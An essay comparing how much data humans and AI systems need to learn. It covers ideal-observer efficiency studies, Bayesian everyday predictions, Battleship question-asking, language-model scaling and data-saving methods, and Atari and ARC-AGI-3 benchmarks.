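*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the computing power used to train language models grows fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by about 3 per cent. Developers can use the extra computing power to make up for the shortage of new text, most simply by training on the same text several times. *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier findings that up to four passes work almost as well as the same amount of new text, and that passes beyond about forty add little.

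Kim and colleagues studied how well a language model could learn from a fixed amount of text, 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words), with unlimited computing power. With the standard method, making more passes over the text or enlarging the model eventually worsened predictions on new text, because the model was memorising its training data.

Kim and colleagues then increased weight decay, a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small, to as much as 30 times its usual strength. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which helps because each model picks up different patterns. Five 1.4-billion-parameter models combined this way predicted new text as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times as much data, or about 750 million tokens. By extrapolating to infinitely many, infinitely large models, they estimate that data efficiency could improve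 by at most a factor of 5.17.

A smaller model can keep much of this benefit. The researchers had eight models generate text, then trained a single model, the same size as each of the eight, on a mixture of that text and the original training text. It kept 83 per cent of the improvement from combining the eight. Running it takes an eighth as much computing power as running all eight, but the developer still has to train the eight first.

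Kim and colleagues report a larger gain for an existing model that they trained further on mathematical text. Eight combined models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, slightly above the 39.2 per cent of a single model trained on 73 billion. They describe this as a 17.5-fold saving in data. Some of the gain came from better settings rather than more computing power. Smaller batches of text accounted for almost four of the ten percentage points gained over ordinary training on the 4 billion tokens. The model trained on 73 billion tokens did not get the same adjustment, so a fair comparison would probably show a smaller saving.

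Yang and colleagues reduce the data they need by using a model to generate new training documents. Their method finds pairs of similar documents in the original text, trains a model to generate one member of each pair from the other, and uses that model to produce a large new collection. They then train a new model on both the original and generated documents.

One experiment trained every model on 200 billion tokens in total. A model that repeated 10 billion tokens of real text 20 times averaged 47.7 per cent on a set of question-answering tests. Adding generated documents raised this by 2.3 points, while using 200 billion tokens of unique real text raised it by 5.5. Generating documents therefore achieved 42 per cent of the improvement from having 20 times as much real text. In a larger experiment it achieved 48 per cent, but the comparison model there had less than ten times as much real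 text. These comparisons match the number of training tokens but leave out the computation needed to find pairs of similar documents and write new ones. The method also used a separate model to find similar documents, which brought in a little outside information.

Apart from that, the generated documents contain only information that was already in the original text and the training procedure. Yang and colleagues say the method helps because today's models have a poor inductive bias. For example, a model trained on "A is B" often fails to infer "B is A". A better learner would find such connections when it first read the text.

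According to a LessWrong essay about the views of Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, developers will increasingly have to use extra computing power to save data. Game-playing programs that practise inside their own model of the game make the same trade-off. The essay also describes an exception, in which Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on 160 million tokens of cellular automata, and it then learned ordinary text about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. This saved both data and computing power, because the automata gave the model a better starting point.

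Making a model bigger reduces the data it needs, but only up to a limit. The usual formula for a language model's error has one term that depends on the number of parameters and another that depends on the amount of data, and infinitely many parameters would remove only the first. A comment under the essay quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's calculation that this would reduce the data needed by a factor of only about ten. That limit applies to a particular way of training. Kim and colleagues had already chosen the best model size for their standard method, and they still reduced the data needed by a factor of 3.75 by training differently.

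### Near which limit?

A learner is near the limit for its computing budget if no other learner with the same starting information, time and memory would need much less data. It is near the limit on samples if no learner with the same starting information would need much less data, even with unlimited time and memory. A learner that is near the limit on samples is also near the limit for its budget, but the reverse does not hold. Someone who identifies the 120 switches from three trillion noisy examples may be doing about as well as her computer allows, while using ten billion times as many examples as she would need with unlimited computing power.

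Chollet's claim is true only if people learn nearly as much as possible from the samples they see. Resource-rational accounts, which explain human errors as sensible ways of saving mental effort, support only the weaker claim that people learn nearly as much as possible given their limited time and memory. If only the weaker claim is true, a mind with more time or memory could learn more from the same experience. The advantages that Chollet sets aside would then improve the ratio of learning to experience, which he says has little room left to improve.

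On some tasks the two limits are nearly the same. The child who weighs three meanings of "tapir" has almost nothing to calculate, so a faster brain would not let her learn the word from fewer examples. Chollet's defenders can argue that most important learning is like this. An experiment could test that claim by giving people a fixed set of examples and varying how long they can study it. If people do much better with an extra hour and a notebook, they were not near the limit on samples without that help.

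## How close do people come to the optimum where it can be calculated?

People perform almost as well as the evidence allows on a few tasks, and on others they use about a hundredth of the available information. Vision scientists have made most of the measurements, because they can control exactly how much information a picture contains.

### Ideal observers and statistical efficiency

An *ideal observer* is a mathematical model of the best possible performer on a perceptual or judgement task. It is Bayes-optimal and is built with knowledge of how the experimenter generates the pictures. *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* explains that comparing people with an ideal observer controls for how much relevant information the pictures contain. If someone fails to recognise a face in a dark photograph, the comparison shows whether she missed usable information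 or the photograph contained too little.

Horace Barlow, a British vision scientist, brought the measure into vision research in the late 1970s by testing whether people could detect changes in the density of random dots. Suppose an area of the screen holds 100 dots on average, or 120 when the experimenter has added some, and the number varies around either average with a standard deviation of 10. An ideal observer counts the dots, answers "added" if there are more than 110, and is right about 84 per cent of the time. Nobody can do better, because some patterns without added dots have more dots than some patterns with them.

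Suppose a person looking at the same patterns is right 76 per cent of the time. An ideal observer would get that score if it could see only a random half of the dots, because it would then be comparing averages of 50 and 60, with a standard deviation of about 7. The person's *statistical efficiency* is the number of samples an ideal observer needs divided by the number the person needs for the same performance. Here it is 50 per cent.

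| Statistical efficiency | Share of the dots an ideal observer would need | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | all | 84% |
| 50% | a half | 76% |
| 10% | a tenth | 62% |
| 1% | a hundredth | 54% |

Experimenters usually calculate efficiency from d′, the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the observer's estimates. *Evidence for a Global Sampling Process in Extraction of Summary Statistics* gives the formula:

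$$F = \left(\frac{d'_{\text{human}}}{d'_{\text{ideal}}}\right)^2$$

The ideal observer's d′ is 20 ÷ 10 = 2 and the person's is about 1.41, so F is (1.41 ÷ 2)², or about 0.5. The formula squares the ratio because an observer needs four times as many samples to become twice as precise.

A person with an efficiency of 50 per cent might have ignored half of the dots, but she could also have looked at all of them and misjudged their number, with errors as large as the chance variation in the dots. Her d′ would be 1.41 either way.

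The samples in this ratio are dots on a screen, not examples used to learn the task. The ideal observer already knows everything about the task, and the person has usually had instructions and practice. Low efficiency is therefore direct evidence that people leave information unused, but people can reach high efficiency without having learned the task from few examples.

### From dots to words

The highest efficiencies come from very simple pictures. *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making* cites an experiment in which people detected a small increase in contrast with an efficiency of 83 per cent. The standard error was 15 points, so the true figure could be about 70 per cent or nearly 100. The same paper cites Barlow's finding of 50 per cent efficiency for detecting symmetry.

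Barlow's dot-density experiments also found efficiencies of up to about 50 per cent. He and A. van Meeteren later varied the density of random dots to form faint bars. *The statistical efficiency for detecting sinusoidal modulation of average dot density* reports that people reached 50 per cent with a single bar and did worse as the number of bars increased.

People are about 30 per cent efficient at seeing that a field of dots is moving together. *Influence of Correspondence Noise and Spatial Scaling on the Upper Limit* suggests this is partly because the ideal observer has motion detectors in exactly the right places for each display, which the human visual system is unlikely to have.

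Harris and Parker, in *Efficiency of stereopsis in random-dot stereograms*, measured how well people could see a step in depth when each eye viewed a slightly different pattern of dots. Efficiency was about 20 per cent with fewer than 30 dots but fell to 2 per cent or less as the number of dots rose. Nearly all of the loss came from unused information rather than errors in the information people did use. Twenty per cent of 30 dots is 6, and 2 per cent of 300 would also be 6, so people may have gained little from the extra dots.

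*Human Efficiency for Recognizing 3-D Objects in Luminance Noise* (Tjan, Braje and colleagues, 1995) tested more familiar shapes. Viewers had to name a wedge, cone, cylinder or pyramid shown from one of eight angles in random visual noise, like the snow on an old television. The researchers adjusted the contrast until the viewer was right 79 per cent of the time. They then simulated an ideal observer that compared each noisy picture with all 32 clean ones, and found the contrast it needed for the same score.

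Efficiency was between 3 and 8 per cent, depending on whether the objects were shaded, drawn in outline or shown as silhouettes. Efficiency in this kind of task depends on the square of the contrast, so people needed three to six times as much contrast as the ideal observer. The only two viewers were co-authors of the paper, and both had practised a good deal. The same two people reached 12.5 to 16.3 per cent with capital letters. Denis Pelli and his colleagues had earlier reported 12 to 20 per cent for letters.

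People are less efficient at identifying whole words. *Seeing and Hearing a Word* puts their efficiency for short words at roughly 1 per cent, so a reader needs ten times the contrast an ideal observer needs. People identify a single feature of a word, such as one stroke, with an efficiency above 20 per cent, but they combine the features with an efficiency below 5 per cent. The overall efficiency is the product of the two, and 5 per cent of 20 per cent is 1 per cent.

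*The remarkable inefficiency of word recognition* (2003) reports that people can't read even the five most common three-letter words unless they can identify each letter separately. An ideal observer that knew it would see one of five common words could recognize the word from an image so blurred that every individual letter was doubtful. People's efficiency is inversely proportional to the length of the word, so they read a six-letter word half as efficiently as a three-letter one. Adults still have this limitation after reading perhaps a billion letters, even though that is plenty of data from which to learn the shapes of whole words.

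In several of these experiments, efficiency fell as people had to combine more bars, dots or letters. People come closest to the limit when the evidence is simple and there is little of it. This supports Chollet somewhat for tasks with only a few clear examples, but is evidence against him for tasks where the useful information is spread thinly over a lot of data.

In the object and letter tests, the ideal observer knows every pixel of every possible picture and exactly where on the screen it will appear, while human vision has to recognise a cone of any size in any position. A defender could object that this makes the comparison unfair. Tjan and colleagues agree that uncertainty about position explains much of the loss. An ideal observer with the same uncertainty would do worse, so people's efficiency relative to it would be higher. But the viewers had the information about position available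 and could not make full use of it.

### Sight and touch

Some of the best evidence that people come close to the optimum is from experiments on combining two senses. In a 2002 experiment by Marc Ernst and Martin Banks, people judged the height of a ridge about 55 millimetres tall by sight, by touch with a finger and thumb, or by both. Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005) cite it among the experiments that found people combine the senses nearly optimally.

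Ernst and Banks first tested each sense on its own. By touch, people could reliably distinguish heights that differed by about 8.5 per cent. By sight they could distinguish differences of 4 per cent when the picture was clear, and only 20 per cent when it was very noisy. Let T be this smallest distinguishable difference for each sense. The best way to combine two independent estimates is to take an average in which the weight on sight is

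$$w_{\text{sight}} = \frac{T_{\text{touch}}^2}{T_{\text{sight}}^2 + T_{\text{touch}}^2}$$

and touch gets the rest. For a clear picture the weight on sight should be about 82 per cent, and for the noisiest picture about 15 per cent.

The researchers then secretly made the two senses disagree. If a ridge looks 58 millimetres tall and feels 52, an optimal observer should judge it to be about 56.9 millimetres when the picture is clear and 52.9 when it is very noisy. As the noise increased, people's judgements shifted from sight towards touch much as the formula predicted. The noise level changed at random from trial to trial, so people had to find the right weights in the one second each ridge was present.

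Combining two estimates should also give a more precise result than either alone. If someone can just detect a difference of 8.5 per cent by sight alone or by touch alone, the best combination of the two would let them detect a difference of about 6 per cent. People's precision with both senses was close to the predicted values too.

The formula takes the precision of each sense as given. If someone's sight and touch each use only 4 per cent of the information available to them, her overall efficiency is still 4 per cent even when she combines the two estimates perfectly. People can therefore combine their senses near-optimally while using each one very inefficiently. *Seeing and Hearing a Word* reports that people combine eye and ear more efficiently than they combine the parts of a word. Gepshtein and colleagues also point out that the near-optimal results came from experiments where the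 visual and touch signals coincided in space.

### Predicting films, poems and pharaohs

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, looked for the same kind of optimality in ordinary judgements. They asked two groups of students, one of 208 and one of 142, to make predictions that were each based on a single number, such as how much a film will take in total if it has taken 40 million dollars so far, or how long a man will live if he is 39 now. Each student answered one question on each of five topics.

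Let t be the amount so far and T the total. If someone is equally likely to come across the film at any point in its run, the probability of seeing t is 1/T for every T larger than t. Bayes' rule then gives

$$p(T \mid t) \propto \frac{1}{T}\, p(T)$$

where p(T) is the prior. Griffiths and Tenenbaum took the priors from records of more than 5,000 films, 1,000 poems and so on, and used the median of the result as the optimal prediction. The shape of the prior makes a large difference:

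- *Films.* Most films take modest amounts and a few take enormous ones, so p(T) is roughly proportional to T raised to the power −1.7. Half of the probability then lies above 1.5t. The best prediction is 60 million dollars for a film that has taken 40 million, and 9 million for one that has taken 6 million.
- *Life spans.* These cluster around 75 years. The best prediction is about 75 for a man of 18, 39 or 51, and a little more than his present age for a man of 96.
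- *Pharaohs' reigns.* The best prediction adds a constant of about 6.5 years to however long the pharaoh has ruled.

The students' median answers were indistinguishable from the optimal ones for life spans, film takings, film lengths, poem lengths and the careers of members of the US House of Representatives, and close to optimal for the baking times of cakes. They overestimated the pharaohs' reigns, but 35 other students also overestimated the length of a typical reign, giving a median of 30 years. With a prior based on that belief, the best prediction adds about 12.4 years to the time a pharaoh has already ruled, which matched the first group's answers well.

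These results are strong evidence against the view that people ignore prior probabilities, because the researchers did not adjust the main predictions to fit the students' answers. But the researchers did not measure how many films or deaths the students had come across before they knew the distributions. The students had roughly twenty years of experience, and an ideal learner might have acquired equally good priors from much less.

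Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, object that the answers are optimal only as a group. Imagine a thousand people who each remember the age at which one man died and know nothing else about life spans. Asked about an 18-year-old, each person gives the age she remembers. Individual answers might range from 40 to 100, but the median will be about 75, close to the optimal prediction. If life spans have a standard deviation of 16 years, individual predictions would be off by about 18 years on average, whereas always answering 75 would be off by about 13.

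Mozer and colleagues built simple models of this kind and found that they could account for the group's accuracy if each student used only two remembered cases. The spread of the answers also fitted this explanation better than the assumption that each student knew the full distributions. If they are right, the students used almost none of their experience of the hundreds of films they had seen.

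Stephan Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Michael Kalish replied in 2009 with an experiment on individuals. They repeatedly used each person's answer to set that person's next question. Someone who remembers only a few cases should keep returning to the same few values, while someone who knows the whole distribution should give answers that are spread out like the real quantities. The answers were inconsistent with the few-cases model. This is a good reply about what individuals know, but it doesn't show how efficiently they learned it.

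### Choosing what to find out

In these experiments the researcher decides what evidence people see. Outside the laboratory, people often choose what evidence to gather, and choosing well can reduce how much they need.

The simplest test is a *bandit problem*, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A player has a fixed number of plays on several machines with different chances of paying out, and each play can earn money and provides information. Suppose machine A is known to pay 1 dollar 55 per cent of the time, while machine B's chance of paying a dollar is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. With two plays left, playing A twice earns 1.10 dollars on average. If the player tries B first, that play earns 50 cents on average. If B pays, which happens half the time, she should play it again, because its expected chance of paying has risen to two thirds. If it doesn't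 pay, she should switch to A. This plan earns about 1.11 dollars on average, so she should try B first even though it looks worse.

A computer can find the best plan for longer games by working backwards from the last play. In 2013, Shunan Zhang and Angela Yu compared people's choices in such games with several models. The best match was a "forgetful" learner that gives old results less weight, as if the machines might have changed, and looks only partly ahead. The machines stayed the same within each game, so forgetting wasted samples. But this strategy still came closer to the optimal player's earnings than the other simple strategies they tested.

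Anselm Rothe, Brenden Lake and Todd Gureckis adapted the game *Battleship*, in which a player has to find ships hidden on a grid. They showed people partly revealed boards, let them ask any question in ordinary language, and calculated how informative each question was. People asked varied and useful questions but rarely the best ones. When people were given a list of questions to compare, they strongly preferred the best. People seem to be better at judging questions than at inventing them.

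Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, extended this to full games with 42 people playing in pairs. One player saw the whole eight-by-eight board, and the other could ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions and fire up to 40 shots. The researchers calculated the expected information from each question as

$$\text{EIG} = H\big(\varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,p\big) - H(\varepsilon)$$

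where p is the probability that the true answer is yes, ε is the chance of a wrong answer, and H(x) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability x. They set ε at 10 per cent. A question that is equally likely to get a yes or a no then provides 0.531 bits, the maximum. If the chance of a yes is only one in five, the question provides about 0.36 bits, which is roughly what people's questions averaged.

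| Player | Bits per question | Questions per game | Shots per game | Targeting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.351 | 8.2 | 28.3 | 0.615 |
| Program that asks nothing | none | 0 | 28.8 | 0.614 |
| GPT-5 | 0.470 | 8.0 | 22.8 | 0.716 |
| GPT-4o with Bayesian calculations | 0.513 | 15.0 | 20.1 | 0.782 |

The targeting score combines the share of shots that hit a ship with the share of ship squares hit, and its maximum is 1. GPT-5 and GPT-4o are language models. In the last row, an added program chooses GPT-4o's questions and shots by calculating probabilities.

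People obtained 66 per cent of the maximum information per question, so gathering 10 bits would take them about 28 questions, compared with about 19 if they asked the best possible questions. They also left almost half of their questions unused, even though asking a question did not use up a shot and pairs who asked more tended to score higher.

The program that asks no questions always fires at the square most likely to contain a ship, given the hits and misses so far. It scored as well as people who had eight answers, probably because people learned much less from the hits and misses than the program did, and the answers only made up the difference. GPT-4o had a similar weakness. Choosing better questions for it raised its score from 0.450 to only 0.471, while choosing its shots by calculation raised it to 0.727.

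The comparison isn't quite even, because people got answers from other people, who were right 92.5 per cent of the time, while the models got answers from GPT-5, which was right about 94 per cent of the time on the same kind of question. That difference is too small to explain the gap. Grand and colleagues conclude that people are remarkably good at asking useful questions but are not Bayes-optimal.

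### Can an optimal model explain anything?

Several psychologists have argued that much of the evidence for human optimality is weaker than it looks. Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis complained in 2012 that Bayesian models are too flexible, because a researcher can often adjust the prior, the likelihood and the penalty for errors after seeing what people did, until the behaviour comes out as optimal.

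In the film example, the best prediction depends on how errors are penalised, even when the prior and the data stay the same. For a film that has taken 40 million dollars so far, the best prediction is 60 million if the penalty is the size of the error. If the penalty is the square of the error, the best prediction is the average of the possible totals, about 96 million. If only a correct answer counts, it is 40 million, the single most probable total.

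Griffiths and Tenenbaum largely avoided this by using real records and the same rule on every topic. For their question about how long a caller would stay on hold, however, they had no reliable records, so they inferred the prior from the students' answers. The good fit on that topic is therefore not evidence that the answers were optimal.

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis also complained in 2013 that researchers tend to report the tasks on which people look optimal and leave out similar tasks on which they don't. If so, a long list of successes is weak evidence of how well people do in general.

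In 2018, Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison reviewed a large number of perceptual experiments and found suboptimal decisions in many of them. One common error is to adjust too little when one answer is more likely than the other. If the experimenter adds dots on 80 per cent of the trials, for example, the ideal observer lowers its cutoff from 110 dots to about 103, but people typically lower theirs by less. Rahnev and Denison recommended that researchers stop asking whether people are optimal and look for a model that explains both good and bad decisions.

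These criticisms apply less strongly to the measurements of statistical efficiency, because the researcher sets the prior and the noise in advance and counts every mistake equally, which leaves little room to adjust the model afterwards. These measurements are the most trustworthy part of the evidence, and they range from about 1 to 83 per cent.

### Allowing for effort

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths offered an influential defence of human judgement in 2020, which they call *resource-rational analysis*. It asks for the best use of a limited mind rather than the best use of the data. Among all the methods h that a mind could run, the resource-rational one is

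$$h^* = \operatorname*{arg\,max}_h \big\{ \mathbb{E}[\text{value of the result of } h] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost of running } h] \big\}$$

where the cost includes time and mental effort.

Mozer and colleagues' students, with their two remembered cases each, look quite different on this view. Suppose that someone predicts an 18-year-old's life span by recalling several men and averaging their ages at death, and that recalling each man costs her as much as two extra years of error:

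| Men recalled | Average error (years) | Error plus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.1 | 20.1 |
| 2 | 15.6 | 19.6 |
| 3 | 14.7 | 20.7 |
| 10 | 13.4 | 33.4 |

Two is the best number. Even unlimited recall would reduce the error only to about 12.8 years, so she loses fairly little accuracy by ignoring nearly everything she knows.

*Loose LIPS Sink Ships* (2024), an earlier Battleship paper by Grand's group, applies the same idea to questions. Its model generates a few candidate questions and picks the most informative. With so few candidates, it will often miss the best question, which fits the finding by Rothe and his colleagues that people recognise good questions more easily than they invent them.

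The approach explains errors that would otherwise look arbitrary, but it has the flexibility that Bowers and Davis complained about. In the life-span example, recalling two men is best if the effort of recalling each one is equivalent to between 0.9 and 2.4 years of error. If the effort is greater, one is best, and if it is less, three or more. A researcher who estimates the effort from people's behaviour can therefore make almost any number optimal. She can test the claim only if she measures the effort separately, for example by paying people more for accuracy and predicting how many more cases they will recall.

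Other evidence can rule out particular shortcuts. On some accounts, people consider only a few hypotheses at a time. In the extreme case, only one answer comes to mind, with a chance equal to its probability, and the person gives it. If one answer has a probability of 80 per cent and the other 20, she is right 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), compared with 80 per cent if she always gave the more probable answer. *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making* calculates that this method could reach an efficiency of at most 44 per cent in the contrast experiment. People reached 83 per cent, so they must have been using a better method.

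Resource-rational analysis therefore redefines near-optimality relative to people's limited cognitive resources. It can show that people do nearly as well as those resources allow, but not that they learn from nearly as few samples as possible. The woman who recalls two men could use a diary, an external tool of the kind Chollet mentions, to make up for the effort of recall. But a diary would not help someone read a blurred word, because the information is already on the page and some of it is lost when the reader combines it.

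## Do people learn from less data than machines do?

People learn to talk and to drive from far less data than AI systems do, but in some video games machines now learn at least as much as people from the same amount of play. Nobody can calculate how much data an ideal learner would need to learn a whole language or to drive, so the usual evidence that people learn such things efficiently is that machines need more data.

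### Words and miles

Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, assumes a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that comes to about 210 million words in 18 years, which he rounds to 200 million. Developers train the largest language models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens gets about 100,000 times as much language as a person gets by age 18, and one trained on 200 trillion gets about a million times as much.

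The human figure could be several times too high or too low without changing the conclusion. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, the LessWrong essay about Byrnes's views, estimates that a 12-year-old has encountered about 100 million words, and notes that recordings of younger children point to tens of millions.

Patel's other example is a teenager who learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. According to the LessWrong essay, Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a driver, and Tesla's customers have covered 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software. At an average of 30 miles an hour, these distances can be compared with the teenager's practice alone, or with all of her roughly 93,000 waking hours up to the age of 16:

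| Fleet | Hours driven | Compared with 20 hours' practice | Compared with 16 years awake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 6.7 million | 330,000 times | 70 times |
| Tesla | 330 million | 17 million times | 3,600 times |

Patel writes that the gap is at least a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, even when her childhood counts as training. Tesla's mileage supports the lower part of that range. Waymo's real-world mileage does not, though Waymo also trains its software on billions of simulated miles.

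Fleet mileage is also a poor measure of how much data a car needs. The companies don't learn equally from every mile, and their cars keep driving after they become competent. Both companies want a car that is safer than a newly qualified teenager, so the figures don't compare learners at the same level of skill.

### Language models on a child's ration

The BabyLM Challenge tests how well a machine can learn language from about as many words as a child receives. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes it as a competition, running since 2023, to build good language models from a realistic number of words. Entrants must use fewer than 100 million words in the main track and fewer than 10 million in a smaller one. The tests mostly measure grammar, for example by checking whether a model assigns a higher probability to "the keys are on the table"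 than to "the keys is on the table".

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning models in the first round did better on the challenge's tests than models trained on trillions of words. Much of the usual training text is therefore unnecessary for learning grammar. Many entrants tried to imitate childhood by giving their models simple text first, but this helped little. In the 2024 round, the organisers found that scores rose strongly with the computing power entrants used. No entry in the track that added pictures beat the organisers' baseline models.

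These results shrink the gap for grammar, but they don't close it for the other things a 13-year-old has learned from a similar number of words, such as how to follow an argument or tell when someone is joking. Developers train models on trillions of tokens largely because they want them to know law, medicine and programming, which no child learns from 100 million words either.

### Counting what people see

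A child also sees, hears and touches things while she learns to talk. In 2024 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, estimated how much data a child takes in through the eyes. He multiplied 2 million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes a second each and by the 16,000 hours that a four-year-old has been awake, which gives about 1,150 terabytes. A language model trained on 10 trillion tokens, at 2 bytes each, has received 20 terabytes. By this count the child has received about 57 times as much data as the model.

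*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* corrects three of his figures:

- Measurements on guinea pigs suggest that an optic nerve fibre carries about 10 bits a second, where LeCun assumed 80.
- The two eyes see almost the same scene, so the second adds about 20 per cent to the information from the first, rather than doubling it.
- Developers of openly available models now train on up to 40 trillion tokens.

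With these corrections, a 12-year-old has received about 300 terabytes through her eyes, compared with 80 terabytes of stored text for the model. Text can be compressed to perhaps 4 bits a token, and on that basis the 12-year-old has received about 15 times as much information as the model. On the same assumptions, a four-year-old has received about 86 terabytes, so LeCun's factor of 57 falls to about 1 for stored text and 4 for compressed text.

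Patel also counts the senses, but he estimates only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which would be far less data than the machines get. His estimate and the LessWrong essay's differ on how much data a second of vision contains. A hundred billion tokens, spread over the 380 million waking seconds of an 18-year childhood, is about 260 tokens a second. The essay's 12 million bits a second, at 4 bits a token, is 3 million tokens a second. As with the falling apple, most of those bits record things like the texture of a wall, which have no bearing on what the child is learning. Nobody knows how many of them help her learn, so the total could support either side.

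Patel and Byrnes both reply that blind and deaf people are no less intelligent than anyone else. Byrnes recalls, without having checked, that vision supplies more than 99 per cent of the data reaching the brain. If so, a child born blind misses almost all of that data and still learns to speak and reason as well as a sighted child, so the quantity of visual data cannot explain why people need so few words.

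This is a good argument against counting raw bits, but its strength depends on how much information the other senses supply. The LessWrong essay suggests that hearing, touch and the rest might double the visual total. On that guess, a blind child would still receive about 15 times as much information as the text contains. Patel's further claim that deaf people take in far fewer than 200 million words is less certain, because sign languages are full languages and a deaf child with signing parents may see nearly as much language as other children hear. Byrnes adds that a fair count would include the pictures and video developers now use to train models, which would raise the machines' total too.

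### Would a bigger model need less data?

The human brain has about 100 to 150 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If each is roughly equal to one parameter, the brain is perhaps 15 to 20 times the rumoured size of the largest language models. Larger models learn more from each token, so size might explain some of the gap.

Patel's calculation that even unlimited parameters would save only about a factor of ten relies on a formula from DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study:

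$$L = L_0 + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

L is the model's error in predicting text, N is its number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. L₀ is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. In the study, α was 0.34 and β was 0.28.

When computing power is split optimally between model size and data, the parameter term is β/α, or about 0.82, times as large as the data term. An infinitely large model has no parameter term, so its data term can grow to 1.82 times the original before its total error matches that of the finite model. The data term shrinks slowly as D grows, in proportion to 1/D^0.28, so D can fall by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5.

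A model 15 times larger, which is roughly the brain's advantage, would need about a quarter of the data. The savings are larger for a model that is small for its data, as many commercial models are because small models are cheaper to run. If a developer has used ten times as much text as the best balance of model size and data requires, making the model infinitely large would reduce the data needed by a factor of about 29.

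None of these factors comes close to 100,000. Patel concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether". That seems right for this formula, though Kim and colleagues trained differently and did better than it allows.

### Learning from scratch and learning within a prompt

When people compare 200 million words with trillions of tokens, they count all of a machine's training as the training needed for each thing it can do. People rarely count their own learning that way. When an accountant learns a new spreadsheet function in five minutes, nobody adds her schooling or the evolution of her brain to that time.

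A language model can also learn from its *prompt*, the text a user gives it, without any change to its parameters. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a leading model often learns an unfamiliar notation from one example, or uses a programming tool correctly after reading its manual once. This is the kind of learning to compare with the accountant's, and here the model's sample efficiency looks much like hers. But what the model learns this way is lost with the prompt unless someone saves it.

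Patel's best reply concerns skills too large to pick up from a prompt, which developers add by training an already trained model further. He writes that each skill takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write examples and marking schemes, and that the model then attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student would do a textbook problem once or twice. Both the model and the student have prior training in this comparison, yet the student needs far less practice.

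The question is harder to settle for driving, because nobody has run a fair experiment. Byrnes accepts that a person's 30 hours of lessons are not comparable to a fleet's entire driving history. But he argues that no known general algorithm could train for the equivalent of 18 years on virtual worlds, books and videos and then learn to drive in 30 hours, since somebody would surely have used it by now. A commenter in the same discussion estimated a 60 per cent chance that a greatly enlarged version of an existing game-playing program could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving.

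Part of the reason nobody has tried may be the limited memory in the car. The computer in a current Tesla has 16 gigabytes, enough for about 32 billion parameters, and the brain has over 4,000 times as many synapses. A small model needs more data to reach the same skill, so some of the billions of miles may be needed only because the software has to fit in the car.

### Two hours of Atari

The program in that reply was EfficientZero V2, which plays old Atari video games. These games make a cleaner test because researchers can give a machine the same playing time as a person. In *EfficientZero V2*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained the program from scratch on each of 26 games for 100,000 decisions, or about two hours of play. The human scores in this field come from a professional games tester who had about two hours' practice on each game.

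EfficientZero V2 learns to predict what the game will do next, then tries out possible moves inside its own predictions before it makes one. It also returns to its earlier experience and draws new lessons from it as its predictions improve. Wang and colleagues score each game as

$$\frac{\text{program's score} - \text{score of random play}}{\text{human score} - \text{score of random play}}$$

so that 0 is random play and 1 is human level. The program's average was 2.43 and its median 1.29. It beat the human score in 15 games and fell short in 11.

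| Game | Random | Human | EfficientZero V2 | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400.1 | 13.8 |
| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 61,810 | 7.4 |
| Q*bert | 164 | 13,455 | 16,058 | 1.2 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 | 0.05 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 | 0.001 |

The median is a better summary than the average, because two games, Breakout and Demon Attack, contribute over 40 per cent of the total used to calculate the average. Most of the games the program wins are fast arcade games that reward the player every few seconds, where its reflexes help as well as its learning. It does worst in games where the player has to explore for a long time before scoring. In Private Eye, for example, the player has to search a city for clues, and a person already knows what a clue is.

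The program did better than the tester on more than half of the games after the same two hours, although the tester brought a lifetime of experience to each game and the program started with none.

Byrnes objects that the games a program plays inside its own predictions should count when we compare it with people, because a person who replays a game in her head takes in nothing new while she does so. He is right that the program does a huge amount of work per hour of play, but sample efficiency measures how much data a learner takes from outside, so imagined games don't count.

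Sample efficiency in this field has improved quickly. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), which introduced the original EfficientZero, reports an average of 1.90, a median of 1.16 and 14 wins in the same 26 games. DQN, DeepMind's 2015 program, reached a median of 0.96 with 500 times as much play.

### How ARC-AGI-3 counts actions

Chollet's organisation, ARC Prize, has built a test meant to measure learning efficiency in people and machines on the same scale. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that a developer can generate millions of puzzles similar to the earlier ARC ones and train a model on them, so a good score on those puzzles partly reflects practice. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the test's code numbers for colours, although the prompt had not mentioned them.

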